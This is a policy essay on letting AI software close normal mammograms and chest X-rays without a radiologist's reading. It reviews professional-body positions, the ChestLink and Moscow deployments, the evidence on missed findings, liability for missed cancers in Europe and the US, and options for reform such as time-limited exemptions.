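In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on developing a route to market for autonomous AI. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reports that they expressly included software that identifies normal exams. They argued that there were no research-based criteria for showing that such software would work at different sites. That objection was fair at the time and still applies, because large differences between machines and sites have been found since. The rest of their case, that the technology was far from safe enough, was based on much older software.

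In a letter to the US health department, the American College of Radiology (2026) argued that the main user of a clinical AI tool should be someone qualified to perform the same service without it, because only such a person can reduce the risk of its mistakes. Rule-out would not meet this standard for closed exams, because they have no such user. The College also argued that AI currently tends to increase radiologists' work because they spend time checking its output. This partly supports rule-out, since closing exams is the only design in which nobody has to check.

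At its 2026 annual meeting, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a set of steps for facilities to follow. The college's registry for monitoring AI compares the software's output with radiologists' reports. This comparison is useful when AI assists a radiologist, but an exam closed by AI alone would have no radiologist's report to compare.

AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that the college of radiologists in Australia and New Zealand has also called for close human supervision of autonomous AI, in a position statement. Such bodies know the work well, but their members earn their living from it. The companies arguing for autonomous AI have a financial interest too, so both sides' claims call for caution.

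### Has Europe done this before with chest X-rays?

Europe allowed a product to report some X-rays autonomously four years before it certified Vara's. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced a class IIb certificate for ChestLink. The software reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only if it is highly confident that the image shows no abnormality, and it leaves all other images to radiologists. Oxipit introduces it in stages, first on a hospital's stored images, then on new ones with radiologists checking the reports, and finally autonomously.

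ChestLink showed that the Medical Device Regulation's classes could accommodate autonomous normal reports, but it did not lead to wide use. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and found a lack of large studies on integrating the leading commercial products, including Oxipit's, into national health systems. They attribute this to legal barriers that only a few countries have overcome.

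One of those places is Moscow, which has a special legal framework for testing AI in radiology. Software sorted 575,549 chest X-rays from preventive check-ups and closed 54.8% of them, which cut costs by 43.7% over five months. Of the closed images, 290 were abnormal, or about 9 per 10,000. This is the largest test of rule-out in live use for any kind of X-ray, though Vasilev and colleagues, who reported the results, include people who ran the test.

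The reported sensitivity of 99.9% is probably too high. It implies that 45% of people at a preventive check-up had an abnormal chest X-ray and that the software raised no false alarms. The same review gives 1% to 20% as the usual share of abnormal images, so every referred image was very likely counted as abnormal. If the true share were in that range, sensitivity would be between 95% and 99.7%, given the 290 misses.

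Some of the review's other figures also need care. It reports that 28% of images were sorted autonomously in a Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, but 28% is the share of normal images. The counts in the same table give 8.5% of all images. The review describes its 42.3% average across studies as weighted, but it is the plain average, so a study of 810 images counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the pooled evidence as low but conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, which goes further than that rating supports.

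Chest X-rays are also legally simpler than mammograms. Most countries never required two physicians to read them, so one certificate removes one reader instead of two. Many patients have symptoms and a referring doctor, who may look at the image and will see them again if the symptoms persist. A woman who attends screening usually has neither symptoms nor a referring doctor. However, a chest X-ray can show dozens of abnormalities, while mammogram software only has to look for one disease.

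The staged introduction is the ChestLink condition that would transfer most directly to breast screening. A programme could first run the software on its own machines without acting on the results, then have radiologists read the exams the software would have closed as normal. It would leave such exams unread only if the number of missed cancers stayed below a limit set in advance.

### Who is liable for a missed cancer?

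Suppose software reports a woman's mammogram as normal without a physician reading it, and she finds a lump a year later. In most European countries, she could make a claim against the clinic for negligence or against the manufacturer for a defective product.

A negligence claim normally depends on what a competent doctor would have done. No doctor read this exam, so the woman's lawyers would instead ask whether the clinic used the software within its certified purpose, how it chose the cut-off, whether it should have excluded her exam and whether it noticed that scores had drifted. If the clinic had good answers, it might not have been negligent, even though the tumour was plain to see.

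The manufacturer's liability does not depend on fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a company that discloses that its software misses 2% of screen-detected cancers can argue that a single miss is consistent with that disclosure. The Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have eased fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

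Either way, the woman has to show that closing the exam made a difference. In the invented cohort, the AI closed the exams of eight women with cancer. All eight could complain, and an expert who looked back at the images would probably support the three whose tumours were visible. Radiologists would have diagnosed only one of the eight, but nobody could tell which one because no radiologist read the exams. Courts might therefore compensate too many women, or none if they insist on proof.

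Denmark and Sweden handle this better, through patient compensation schemes that do not require patients to prove that anyone was at fault. Compensation depends on whether an experienced specialist would have acted differently, which can be judged even if no specialist was involved. Such a scheme would probably compensate the three women with visible tumours in the invented cohort, and a screening programme could estimate the cost beforehand and weigh it against the readings it saves.

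In the United States, the physician who signs the report is the obvious person to sue. According to Diagnostic Imaging, missed breast cancer is a leading cause of malpractice claims in both the United States and Britain. With autonomous rule-out, no physician would sign the report, so Congress would have to decide whether patients would claim against the facility, the manufacturer or an insurance fund instead. If a law allowed AI to close exams without settling liability, hospitals would be reluctant to use it.

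### Should these rules change?

One reason to keep requiring a physician is the lack of published outcomes for women whose mammograms were read only by software. The requirement also keeps enough human readers employed to notice faults and to take over after a bad software update. Finally, most of the women are healthy and came because a health service invited them, so the service has good reason to be cautious about lowering its standards.

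The strongest argument for change is that some of the rules prevent the research that would justify changing them. Under present law, an American facility cannot join a trial that leaves exams unread by a physician, and a German one would need an exception to the rule that two physicians read each exam. Such rules need at least an exemption for research.

The rules may also protect women less than they appear to, because they specify who reads a mammogram but not how well. The American statute dates from 1992, when the alternative to a certified physician was an untrained one. A tired radiologist who spends a few seconds on an exam tagged normal complies with it. If the law requires a signature but the workload makes real reading impossible, physicians will sign anyway and be blamed for the software's decisions. In countries with too few radiologists, the realistic alternative to AI may be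 a longer wait for results or no screening at all.

The Moscow framework and ChestLink's staged introduction suggest a middle course in which a legislature permits rule-out for a limited time at named sites. The law could require a cut-off fixed in advance, a list of exams that the AI may never close, regular audits, public reporting of missed cancers, compensation without proof of fault, and an automatic return to human reading if misses exceed a limit. In Europe, the law could also provide the public-interest basis that the GDPR requires and define who is clinically responsible for a closed exam. Bernstein and colleagues note that regulators and professional societies are discussing rule-out. A time-limited exemption would be a much smaller change for them to accept than a general repeal of the physician requirement.
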